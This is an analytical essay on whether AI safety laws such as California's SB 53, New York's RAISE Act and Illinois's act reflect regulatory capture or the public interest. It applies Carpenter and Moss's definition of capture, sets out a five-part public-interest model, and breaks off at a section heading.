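# Telling regulatory capture from public-interest regulation in AI policy

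## The accusation of capture and the AI safety laws it is aimed at

Regulatory capture occurs when a special interest, usually the regulated industry, steers the making or enforcement of rules away from the public interest and toward its own. Critics of AI safety law make this charge from opposite sides. Some say that safety rules would shield the leading companies, above all Anthropic and OpenAI, from their rivals. Others say that AI companies have kept binding rules weak or absent.

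The commentator Erick Erickson made the first accusation in a column for Townhall in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just called on the major developers to slow down together, and wanted Congress to require transparency and third-party audits. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied that if the companies insisted on a regulatory framework of their own, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Erickson argues that an audit is a fixed cost that a large company can absorb easily and a startup cannot, and that a federal approval process based on model size would let Anthropic through and stop its smaller competitors. He gives no figures for compliance costs, and he discloses that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column.

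A milder version of the complaint does not involve a law. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press (in a report the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*) that the big companies are building "a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and chipmakers. This positioning may well hurt smaller firms, but it is a marketing advantage and becomes capture only if it turns into a rule.

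*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence for the second accusation. It applies a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture, drawn from earlier literature and media reports, to 100 articles published around four events: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. It identifies 249 cases that fit a pattern. The most common kinds were "narrative capture", chiefly the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", meaning violations or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The count measures how often these articles describe such conduct, not how often the conduct changed a rule. Breaking a privacy law, for example, does not in itself mean that a company has captured the lawmakers who wrote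 it.

Conrad Stosz, who once led the federal office that tests AI models on a voluntary basis, put the second accusation more concretely to the Associated Press. The companies, he said, are not asking for more oversight from that office; they promise to set their own auditing terms and to pick their own evaluators. (Stosz now works for an evaluation lab, so he has a stake in how this turns out.)

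The two accusations call for opposite remedies. If a rule exists to keep competitors out, a legislature should repeal it or exempt small firms from it, but if companies have weakened a rule, the legislature should restore what they removed. A mistaken accusation can also defeat a rule that would have protected the public. Both accusations can be true at once, because one company can oppose the duties that would cost it money and support the ones that would cost its rivals more, sometimes within a single bill.

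### What the laws require

AI safety laws sort companies by size, using three kinds of measure. They don't distinguish incumbents, the established companies usually said to benefit from protective rules, from entrants trying to get into the market.

The most common yardstick is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Lawmakers count the computation in operations, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs while training a model, and use the total as a stand-in for what the model can do. The state laws in force or about to take effect set the threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Under these laws, a company that has trained or begun to train a model above the threshold is a frontier developer. The other yardsticks are the money spent on training and the company's revenue, which stands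 in for its ability to bear the burden of regulation.

The table gives the laws as they stood in early October 2026. The entry for California's SB 53 follows the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the entry for New York's RAISE Act follows the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The Illinois entry draws on the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the signed act includes the revenue threshold and the yearly audit.

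| Law | Coverage | Main duties | Enforcement | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan, means of shutting a model down, yearly third-party audit | Lawsuits by the Attorney General | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations); heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Public safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
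| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same two lines as SB 53 | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours, disclosure statement filed with the state | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two lines as SB 53 | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Filing and whistleblower duties from January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
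| California SB 813 | AI auditors that seek state designation | Proof of expertise and independence, yearly report | Suspension or loss of designation | Signed September 9, 2026; state criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who conducts a covered AI audit | Registration, independence rules, signed audit report | Removal from the registry, referral to the Attorney General | Signed September 2026; registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 |
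| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; for the upper tier also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | European Commission; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2, 2025; fining powers since August 2, 2026 |

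The other two state acts are modeled on SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

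Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only large frontier developers, those above the revenue line, must also write and publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Each company chooses the risk thresholds in its framework. The state can penalise it for breaking its own commitments, but the statute sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties under the act but don't face that fine.

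The revenue threshold does not separate incumbents from entrants, because it counts all revenue of a company and its affiliates, from any business. A new AI laboratory with a high-revenue parent therefore bears the full set of duties from its first frontier model, while an independent laboratory that has been at the frontier for years does not bear all of them if it runs on investors' money and has little revenue.

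California's legislators gave their reasons in findings at the start of the act. They wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but allowed that such companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need a law of their own. They also noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. One camp of critics can take the last finding as a sign that the law requires little of the leading developers beyond what they were already doing, while the other can take it as a sign that those developers have already done work that later entrants must now do.

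According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns by dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. SB 1047, the predecessor that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed after opposition from the technology industry, would have required audits and made developers liable for some harms.

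New York's act went through a similar change. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the terms of her signing cut back what the legislature had passed that summer, after pressure from the technology industry conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. The amendment that wrote those terms into law was signed on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

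Two of the amendment's changes matter for any argument about who gains from the law. First, it defines a large developer by California's revenue test instead of by spending on computing, for which JD Supra gives the earlier threshold as more than $100 million in total across the company's frontier models. A well-funded startup that spends heavily on training but earns little may therefore no longer count as a large developer. Second, the amendment lowers the maximum penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that a first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million, down from $30 million. New York still goes further than California in places, by setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law, charging large developers for the office's costs, and letting the office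 add reporting requirements by regulation.

Illinois followed the New York pattern and added a yearly audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the audit as the significant step beyond the other two states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports the later start for the framework and the audits. It also describes the three acts as a de facto national standard, since developers of the most advanced models operate in all three states. Federal law could still preempt, or override, the state acts. A White House order, which Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) summarises, called on the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

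California's two laws of September 2026 regulate AI auditors. Under SB 813, whose final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven skill in assessing AI risk. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. AB 1405 is stricter on auditors. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 no one may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without being registered, and a registered auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it.

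The European act applies more broadly than the state laws. It has no revenue threshold, its basic duties cover general-purpose models of any size, and its upper tier starts at a tenth of the American compute threshold. It also relies more on reports to officials. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public transparency reports with the European duty to disclose directly to regulators.

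### Disclosure, audit and approval

The laws in the table use two different regulatory instruments, and some of the fiercest criticism concerns a third that none of them contains. People on both sides of the argument tend to speak of "regulation" as if it were one thing.

A disclosure duty obliges a company to publish or report something. SB 53 consists almost entirely of such duties. No official can hold up a product because of what the company discloses, so a claim that such a duty shuts out competitors has to rest on the cost of writing the documents and the fines for getting them wrong. The claim that companies have kept the rules weak is easier to support, because the developer writes the framework, sets the thresholds in it, and may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets or security. Whether this makes the rules weak depends on what the public and the state can do with the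 information they receive.

Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois act as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk toward requiring them to show that their processes work. Under the Senate-passed text, an outside auditor must see unredacted documents and report whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the act's requirements and its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass.

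Audits support each accusation more strongly than disclosure does. They cost money every year, which is Erickson's complaint, although Illinois requires them only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They also give developers a new way to exert influence, because the developer selects and pays the auditor. The Illinois text forbids either party to hold a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor. In California, where the state will set the criteria for designated auditors, SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so the industry will help decide what a competent audit is.

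Under an approval regime, such as those for new medicines and airliners, a company may not use or sell a product until an authority permits it. The charge of protecting incumbents is most serious here, because the authority can keep an entrant out altogether by refusing permission, and even an honest authority that works slowly does the most harm to the firm with the least cash. The power to refuse permission also gives companies more reason to resist or weaken approval than any other form of regulation. Erickson's prediction about Anthropic and the startups concerned an approval regime, but the measures he attributes to Amodei were transparency and audits. An argument that holds against approval needs further evidence before it can be applied to those measures.

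The disclosure statement required in New York and Illinois is the closest thing to a permit in the state laws. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and neither law lets officials reject it because they think a model is unsafe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. AB 1405 is closer to a true licence, though for auditors rather than developers, because it bars anyone unregistered from auditing.

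## What regulatory capture means and what it takes to show it

### From drifting agencies to rules for sale

Academic work on capture began with the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to oversee the railroads. The political scientists Samuel Huntington, in a 1952 article, and Marver Bernstein, in a 1955 book, described commissions that start out protecting the public and drift toward the industries they oversee. Both drew on an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the act that created the Commission. Olney expected the Commission to take the railroads' view more and more as it aged, while satisfying the popular demand for supervision without supervising much. Carpenter and Moss, in their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), point out that the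 letter is one prediction by a man with a stake in the matter, not evidence of what the Commission went on to do.

In 1971 the economist George Stigler dropped the idea that regulation drifts toward serving industry. As a rule, he wrote, regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His standard examples were state weight limits for trucks and occupational licences, which came mostly from legislatures rather than agencies. On this view, a few firms with a lot at stake can easily act together, while millions of customers who each lose a little have little reason to act or even notice. Politicians who want re-election therefore do better by pleasing the firms.

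Sam Peltzman (1976) and Gary Becker (1983) modeled a less one-sided contest. In Peltzman's model, a politician needs support from customers as well as producers, so he gives neither side everything it wants. In Becker's, pressure groups compete for influence, and the losers push back harder as their losses grow. Under either model, an industry will usually gain something from a rule, so its gain alone doesn't show that the rule was made for it.

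Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the Carpenter and Moss volume, describes how these theories gave both American parties a reason to dismantle anticompetitive rules for airlines, trucking and long-distance telephone calls in the 1970s and 1980s. The regulated industries put up surprisingly little resistance, which is awkward for Stigler's theory, in which concentrated industries are supposed to win. The law professor David Freeman Engstrom argues in *Corralling Capture* that good empirical evidence for the classic account is hard to find. He notes that diffuse interests often do well and that concentrated ones sometimes lose badly.

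### The definition and its terms

Carpenter and Moss wrote their definition in response to this thin record. In their definition, regulatory capture occurs when an industry deliberately and successfully steers its own regulation, "consistently or repeatedly", toward its interests and away from the public's. The term can mean either the process or its result. The definition covers both the law and its application, so a legislature can be captured as well as an agency.

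The words "consistently or repeatedly" mean that a single favor does not count as capture. The state AI safety laws are so new that there is almost no enforcement record in which to look for a pattern, so for now a charge of capture against them has to rest on their text and how it came about.

Carpenter and Moss mention two ways of measuring the public interest. One is what democratic majorities or their representatives repeatedly choose, and the other is the kind of cost-benefit calculation welfare economists make. The choice of measure can change whether regulation counts as captured. In a study of American mine safety for the same volume, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that enforcement varied with the political appointees in charge and with public attention after accidents, in addition to the influence of the mining companies. They call the lenient periods "electorally sanctioned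 pro-business government". Such leniency is consistent with the public interest if elections define it, but may well depart from it if the measure is lives and costs.

Carpenter and Moss ask for a defeasible model of the public interest rather than choosing between the two measures. Such a model states what the public needs from a rule, specifically enough that someone could show it to be wrong. "The public needs safe AI" does not qualify, because no fact could count against it.

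Capture requires intent, meaning that the industry, or part of it, must actively and knowingly push regulation away from the public interest. A rule that benefits the industry is not enough, since the benefit can also result from coincidence, official error, or an agency's own drift, or be a by-product of a rule that serves the public. Motive is not enough either, because nearly every company has a motive to bend the rules that govern it. Only the companies need to have this intent, and an official may not know that anyone has influenced her.

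The word "knowingly" causes some difficulty in AI policy, where executives often say, and may believe, that the rule they favor protects everyone. On a strict reading, executives who sincerely believed this would be cleared of capture, however much they profited. On a more workable reading, capture means that the company sought a particular provision knowing that it would help the company and do the public no good, or more harm than good.

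"Regulated industry" is shorthand for the group most often suspected of capture. Carpenter and Moss accept that labor unions or activists can also skew a rule at the public's expense, since they may value some goods, such as safety or the environment, more than the public does. A campaign group would fit the definition as well as a company would if it won AI safety rules far stricter than any reasonable account of the danger could support.

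### Three requirements

Carpenter and Moss derive three requirements from the definition. Someone who claims that capture has occurred ought to:

- provide a defeasible model of the public interest;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry acted with the intent of producing the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

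They call a showing of all three the gold standard. A scholar who has only one or two should say plainly what remains unproved.

Two cases from their volume show how a persuasive story of capture can fail. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. Later writers, above all the economist Thomas Hazlett, interpreted the refusal as established stations keeping out competitors. When David Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the record, they found that nearly everyone had opposed the wider band. Engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose frequencies to commercial stations. Broadcasters were split, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion. The established stations may have gained from the decision, but there is no evidence that they brought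 it about.

Investigators documented bribery, lavish gifts and improper relationships between oil companies and officials at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Christopher Carrigan argues that the agency favored production over caution because voters and elected legislators wanted more drilling, not because of this misconduct. In his account, the agency was carrying out their wishes when it opened 5.8 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico. Misconduct by an industry does not prove capture unless it can be connected to a change in policy that would not otherwise have happened.

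Carpenter and Moss think the American case closest to the gold standard is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business until its abolition. Critics made all three claims against it. Many argued that its restrictions did not serve the public. At Senate hearings in 1975, Donald Baker of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division blamed the Board's broad discretion and the way the Board used it. He added that regulatory agencies in general had historically used such discretion to favor the companies they oversaw. Wallach reports a consensus that the public benefited once the restrictions on air travel were gone, which supports the critics' claim of harm.

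Even here, Carpenter and Moss say, proof of the third requirement "remains elusive". Baker gave an official's judgment, partly about agencies in general. Completing the case would require tracing particular Board decisions to deliberate efforts by the airlines to obtain them, and showing that the Board would have decided otherwise without that pressure. The Board's abolition makes it easy to assume that the airlines' pressure caused its decisions.

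The case for abolishing the Board's controls did not depend on the link. If a rule harms passengers more than it helps them, that is reason enough to repeal it, regardless of who wrote it or why. A charge of capture adds an explanation of how the bad rule arose, which matters to anyone deciding what to distrust next time or how to keep a replacement from being captured too.

Neither accusation in the AI debate meets all three requirements. In his column, Erickson identifies a motive, a predicted effect on startups and an action, the public request for audits by Anthropic's chief executive. But he does not explain what the public needs from an audit, and there is not yet a federal rule whose text could have shifted. On the other side, Birhane and colleagues define corporate capture as a process by which regulation and public bodies come to serve corporations rather than people. This definition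 omits the industry's intent, so it includes cases that Carpenter and Moss would attribute to error or drift.

The changes to SB 53 would support a charge of capture better than either, because a legislative analysis ties them to opponents' concerns. An accuser would still have to show that the public needed the audits and the lower revenue threshold that the legislature dropped, that the opponents who influenced the changes were companies that stood to gain from them, and that the legislature would have kept the stricter text if those companies had not objected.

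### Weak and strong capture

A successful proof of capture does not yet say what to do about the rule. Under weak capture the public is still better off than it would be with no rule, though by less than it could be. Under strong capture it is worse off. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the volume's last chapter, express the difference in a short formula. Let *B* be a rule's benefits, *K* its ordinary costs, and *C* the loss that capture causes by cutting the benefits or adding to the costs. Let *η* be the smallest net gain that makes regulating worthwhile, which may be zero. Then the rule would be worth having without capture if

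*B* − *K* ≥ *η*,

and capture is strong if it reverses that result:

*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*.

Suppose a rule brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 60, and *η* is zero. Capture that destroys 15 of the net benefit of 40 leaves 25, so it is weak, and the rule is worth keeping and repairing. Capture that destroys 50 is strong, because it leaves the public 10 worse off than with no rule. If a second rule has the same benefits but a cost of 95, a loss of only 10 is enough to make capture strong. The formula separates how much influence an industry had from how much harm that influence did, and a small distortion can make a rule that was only just worth having worse than no rule. This matters for a disclosure law like SB 53. If it mainly requires the leading developers to publish what they already published, its benefits and costs may both be small, and a modest distortion could decide whether it is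 worth keeping.

Repeal is a reasonable answer only to strong capture, and even then replacement may be better. If companies have weakened a rule, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, repealing it would complete the deregulation the companies wanted. For weak capture, Engstrom would look at the design of the agency or the standards that courts use to review it. He is very skeptical of reforms that rest on claims of strong capture, and Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare. Their suspicion is based on a limited set of cases, most involving American agencies and none involving AI regulation.

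A watered-down rule may do worse than no rule, depending partly on whom it covers. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* presents a mathematical model in which one company produces a general AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. In the model, lenient safety rules aimed mainly at the specialist can lower total investment in safety below what the two would have spent without rules. Rules aimed appropriately at both can leave both better off. This result is theoretical, and according to the paper there are few real cases to compare it with. But it gives a reason not to assume that every weakened safety law is better than nothing. If developers had pushed the duties onto the businesses that adapt their models, the result could be strong capture even though the law looked like a partial success.

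### Can anyone meet the standard?

Critics have raised three difficulties with this definition of capture, concerning the evidence of influence, the requirement of intent, and the public interest.

In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, the law professor Cary Coglianese observes that people can see lobbying but not its influence. Influence is the difference between what regulators did and what they would have done without the lobbying, which nobody can observe. The industry's gain is also hard to measure because it depends on the baseline. If lobbying cuts the cost of a rule from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion, the industry is better off than under the first draft but worse off than with no rule. The public may not have lost anything, since the first draft could have imposed costs far out of proportion to its benefits.

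All of this is true, which is why Carpenter and Moss ask for a plausible cause of an appreciable part of the shift rather than for certainty. Historians and courts regularly judge such questions by comparing drafts, checking who asked for a change and when, and asking whether others wanted the same thing for other reasons, which is how the story about the radio commission was discredited. The method works best where there are documents. Engstrom warns that capture is more likely to go unseen in small decisions, such as whether to bring a case, than in formal rulemaking with its public notices and comments. The state AI laws leave enforcement to attorneys general, who can decline to act. Researchers therefore have good records of how the statutes changed before passage, but will have much poorer records of decisions not to enforce them.

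One objection to requiring intent is that it lets real capture escape. Through long contact, regulators may absorb an industry's outlook until they favor the industry without pressure from anyone, which is known as cultural capture. Wallach notes that James Kwak, who develops the idea in the volume, accepts that such cases may not satisfy the editors' definition. Carpenter and Moss concede that their test will miss some capture, but they accept this because they think seeing capture where there is none is now a far more common mistake. They do count cultural influence as capture when companies deliberately try to shape opinion for private benefit and the public suffers for it.

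This seems the right trade for anyone who means to act on the finding. Coglianese lists laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence as other sources of rules that favor some interests over others, and none of them calls for the remedies that fit capture. Restrictions on lobbying, for example, would not correct a legislature's honest mistake about where AI risk lies. Without the requirement of intent, "capture" would also cover any successful persuasion. Engstrom says that cultural capture begins to resemble the ordinary marketplace of ideas, in which some ideas win and others lose. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats industry participation as an important part of making AI policy that can also lead to capture.

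The third and deepest difficulty is that, as Engstrom says, virtually any policy can be framed as serving the public. Wallach suspects that this is why the charge of capture is popular, since it lets accusers question the motives of a policy's supporters without arguing about whether the policy is good. His best example comes from the volume itself, where Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar presents the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco in the 1990s as a victory over capture. But the statute the agency relied on would seemingly have required it to take cigarettes off the market, and one could oppose that without serving the tobacco companies, as every former chief counsel of the agency did. A few years later Philip Morris, the leading manufacturer, lobbied for federal regulation, which Wallach finds easy to read as a bid to keep out new competitors. Cuéllar chose which side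 to call captured based on what he already thought the public needed.

Two people who weigh a small chance of catastrophe differently can agree on every fact about an AI law and still disagree about whether a change to it harmed the public. A defeasible model does not settle that disagreement, but it requires the accuser to state the premises first. An opponent can then challenge them one at a time, and a reader can check whether the verdict still holds under a rival set. If it holds only under the accuser's own values, the dispute is about policy, and both sides should argue it as one.

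### A public-interest model for a frontier AI safety law

The model below is one such account, written for laws like SB 53. It consists of five claims. A supporter of such a law needs all five to be true, and any of them could prove false.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| **Hazard.** The most capable models can contribute to disasters whose victims mostly neither build nor use them. | Tests and incident records show that the models add little to what a criminal or a malfunctioning system could do anyway. |
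| **Underinvestment.** Without a law, developers spend too little on preventing such disasters, because they would bear only part of the loss. | Lawsuits, insurance or reputation already lead developers to take the precautions that the law would require. |
| **Coverage.** The law's thresholds pick out the developers whose models carry the hazard. | Models below the thresholds prove about as dangerous as those above, or most models above them prove harmless. |
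| **Effect.** The law's duties prevent harm, or warn officials and the public early enough to act. | Developers file their documents and change nothing, or serious incidents happen and no useful report arrives. |
| **Proportion.** The protection is worth its full cost, including delayed products and lost competition. | The cost exceeds any reasonable estimate of the harm avoided, or a cheaper rule would protect people equally well. |

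Ball (2025) supports the first three claims, although he does not want a government regulator for AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* instead proposes private certifying bodies, which developers could join in return for protection from some lawsuits. He accepts that advanced models have a high potential for misuse, that software lets one person repeat a harmful act at enormous scale, and that researchers do not fully understand how the systems work. He argues that if an AI agent committed 10,000 frauds in a day, police would have to chase each one while the developer had little obligation to prevent the next. He also notes that only a few firms build frontier models, which makes it practical for the law to address them. His agreement shows that someone can hold these claims without wanting the kind of agency that critics fear, though it does not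 prove the claims.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) disputes the claim of underinvestment. He argues that the general law of torts, contracts and crimes is as ready for AI as it was for earlier inventions, and that a new statute is rarely necessary. If victims of AI-related harm regularly win compensation from developers, and developers take more care as a result, that would support Dickinson over Ball and leave a separate safety law with less to add. His argument is weakest for a disaster so large that the company responsible could not pay for it, since liability beyond what a company can pay gives it no further reason to be careful.

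The claim about coverage is the most likely to become outdated. Ball reports that gains in algorithms alone make training several times more efficient each year, so a costly capability becomes roughly ten times cheaper within about twelve months. A threshold that covers only frontier models today will later include ordinary models from smaller firms. A law that was well targeted when it passed can therefore come to burden new entrants without anyone having planned it.

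In this model, a rule change shifts away from the public interest if it gives up protection worth more than the cost it saves, or adds cost worth more than the protection it provides. The higher revenue threshold in SB 53 released developers with revenue between the old threshold and the new one from the heavier duties. Whether the public lost depends on how many frontier developers fall in that range and how dangerous their models are. Either way, the direct savings went to mid-sized companies and not to the largest ones, which stayed above the threshold while their smaller rivals were spared a cost. That fits poorly with the claim that the leading companies shaped the threshold to keep competitors out.

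The decision to drop independent audits is harder to judge. It saved money for companies above the line, including the largest, but removed a check on whether developers keep their own promises. The public lost something if auditors would have found serious failures, but not if they would have approved whatever they saw. The first years of audits in Illinois should provide some evidence.

If the model failed, that would not by itself establish capture. If tests showed that frontier models pose no special danger, the case for all these laws would fail, but the most likely explanation for the laws might be that legislators were frightened or misinformed. A claim of capture would still have to meet the third requirement by showing that companies deliberately brought the result about.

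### Is AI regulation especially prone to capture?

Several writers, including Metcalf in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), think that AI safety rules are unusually easy for companies to capture. Ball argues this from public choice economics, which studies officials, lobbyists and politicians as people with incentives of their own. He writes that regulated firms often shape rules subtly to suit their business, and that this need not involve corruption. It is especially likely in complex technical fields, where the regulator knows far less than the firms and can hardly avoid deferring to them, and frontier AI is one of the clearest examples.

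He worries at least as much about other interests. Teachers, doctors, lawyers, financial firms and media companies all have something to lose from AI, and a central regulator would give them one place to apply pressure. They might ask that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with professional work. This would protect their jobs from AI without benefiting the AI companies.

Dickinson, in a version of Stigler's argument, says the companies that lawmakers mean to constrain are likely to shape the constraints, because the benefits of a badly designed technology rule go to a few large companies while its costs are spread over everyone else. The R Street Institute, a think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the "Baptists" in the theory of bootleggers and Baptists. The theory is named after laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds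 and bootleggers because they sold more when the shops were shut. Applied to AI, it predicts that sincere campaigners will supply the public case for rules that established companies quietly profit from.

These arguments deserve some weight, but their proponents and others give reasons to limit it. Ball himself says that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for rules that shut out competitors, and that the risks he describes come with almost any regulation of almost any technology. Dickinson would leave more to the courts, but Engstrom points out that courts have a similar weakness. Parties who appear in court often, as a large AI developer would, tend to do better because they have more resources and can choose which cases to settle and which to fight for a favorable precedent. Moving a question from an agency to a court may therefore change the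 form of the companies' advantage without removing it.

Writers also disagree about which way capture would push AI policy. Dickinson and the R Street Institute expect it to produce rules that protect incumbents. The 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were mainly concerned that it would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stresses some goals over others. Someone who accepts that AI policy is highly vulnerable to capture still does not know whether to suspect a given law of being too strict or too lax.

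General arguments about AI regulation can provide only a prior expectation, a rough idea of how often capture occurs in a field before one has examined any particular rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies capture 30 percent of the rules in fields like AI, and an investigator learns that a certain rule benefits the leading company. If such a benefit appears in 90 percent of captured rules, but also in 60 percent of rules that nobody captured, the probability of capture rises only from 30 to about 39 percent. Suppose instead that she had found records of the company deliberately obtaining an exemption for which nobody could offer a public reason. If such evidence turns up for 40 percent of captured rules and 5 percent of the others, the probability rises from 30 to about 77 percent. Both calculations start from the same prior, so the difference between 39 and 77 percent comes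 from what she found out about the rule itself.

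## How an uncaptured rule can still favor large firms

### Reading a law's purpose from its effects

In a 1975 note, George Stigler told researchers to infer a regulation's purpose from who gains, who loses and how much. He wrote that a policy's announced goals may bear no relation to its effects, so "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". An investigator using this method who found that an AI safety law had helped the largest developers could conclude that lawmakers meant it to.

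Carpenter and Moss describe later economists who reasoned the same way. In 1992 W. Kip Viscusi noted that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the federal limit on workplace cotton dust once they complied with it. He presumed they now valued the limit because the cost of meeting it kept newcomers out. But a standard can also survive because the public supports it, or because American institutions make any policy hard to change.

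Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1987 that workplace-safety and environmental rules burdened small firms more than large ones, and they called this predation. They anticipated the objection that the uneven effects might be an innocent by-product, and argued that enforcement choices had made the effects more uneven than necessary. If they described those choices correctly, the choices are better evidence of predation than the uneven effects are, because the rules' stated purpose does not explain the choices.

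In 1989 the economist Roger Noll objected to inferring capture from who benefits. Every regulation redistributes income and so has winners, and anyone who looks for organized winners is almost bound to find some. A strict AI audit law would enrich auditors and perhaps help the developers who can best afford audits. A lax one would save developers money, and repeal would please whichever firms the law had burdened. If each of these outcomes counts as proof of capture, the test can't distinguish captured rules from those that serve the public.

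Stigler's argument still has some force. Every rule benefits someone, but if large, established firms benefit in one industry after another, chance is a poor explanation, and capture looks like the obvious alternative.

### A neutral regulator that learns

In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) argues that larger and older firms would get more favorable decisions even if no firm had political influence or made better products than its competitors. His main case is drug approval, but most of the mathematics also applies to licences and permits.

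An agency must decide whether to let a new product onto the market. The product harms people at some unknown rate *μ*. Across all products this rate averages *m*, with a variance of *s*. The agency watches a series of trials, and the harm it has observed by time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σz*(*t*),

where *z*(*t*) is random noise and *σ* sets how strongly the noise disturbs the results. The agency revises its estimate of *μ* as the trials go on. The variance of that estimate, which measures how uncertain the agency still is, equals

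*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*s* + *t*/*σ*²).

The precision of the estimate, 1/*S*(*t*), starts at 1/*s* and grows by 1/*σ*² in every unit of time. Each month of testing therefore reduces the agency's uncertainty, *S*(*t*), by less than the month before.

The agency could recall a product after approving it, but Carpenter assumes that a recall would not repair its reputation, since the public would conclude that the agency should never have approved the product. Waiting also has drawbacks for the agency, because the patients who need a drug and the firm that makes it press for a decision, both directly and through politicians.

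If the agency knew the true danger, it would approve whenever that danger was below a ceiling set by the benefit of approval. Because it has only an estimate, it waits until the estimate falls to a lower threshold, which Carpenter calls the approval barrier. The gap between the barrier and the ceiling is the value of waiting for more evidence. As uncertainty shrinks, so does the gap, and the barrier rises toward the ceiling. An estimate that was too high for approval in the first month may therefore be acceptable in the twelfth without having changed, because the agency is surer of it. The agency waits because it can still learn something before making a decision it can't reverse, even if it doesn't dislike uncertainty for its own sake.

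A barrier of this kind makes nearly every applicant wait for approval. A company with other products on sale can survive the delay more easily than a start-up, which may run out of cash or lose investors who want to know when sales will begin.

### The advantage of being known

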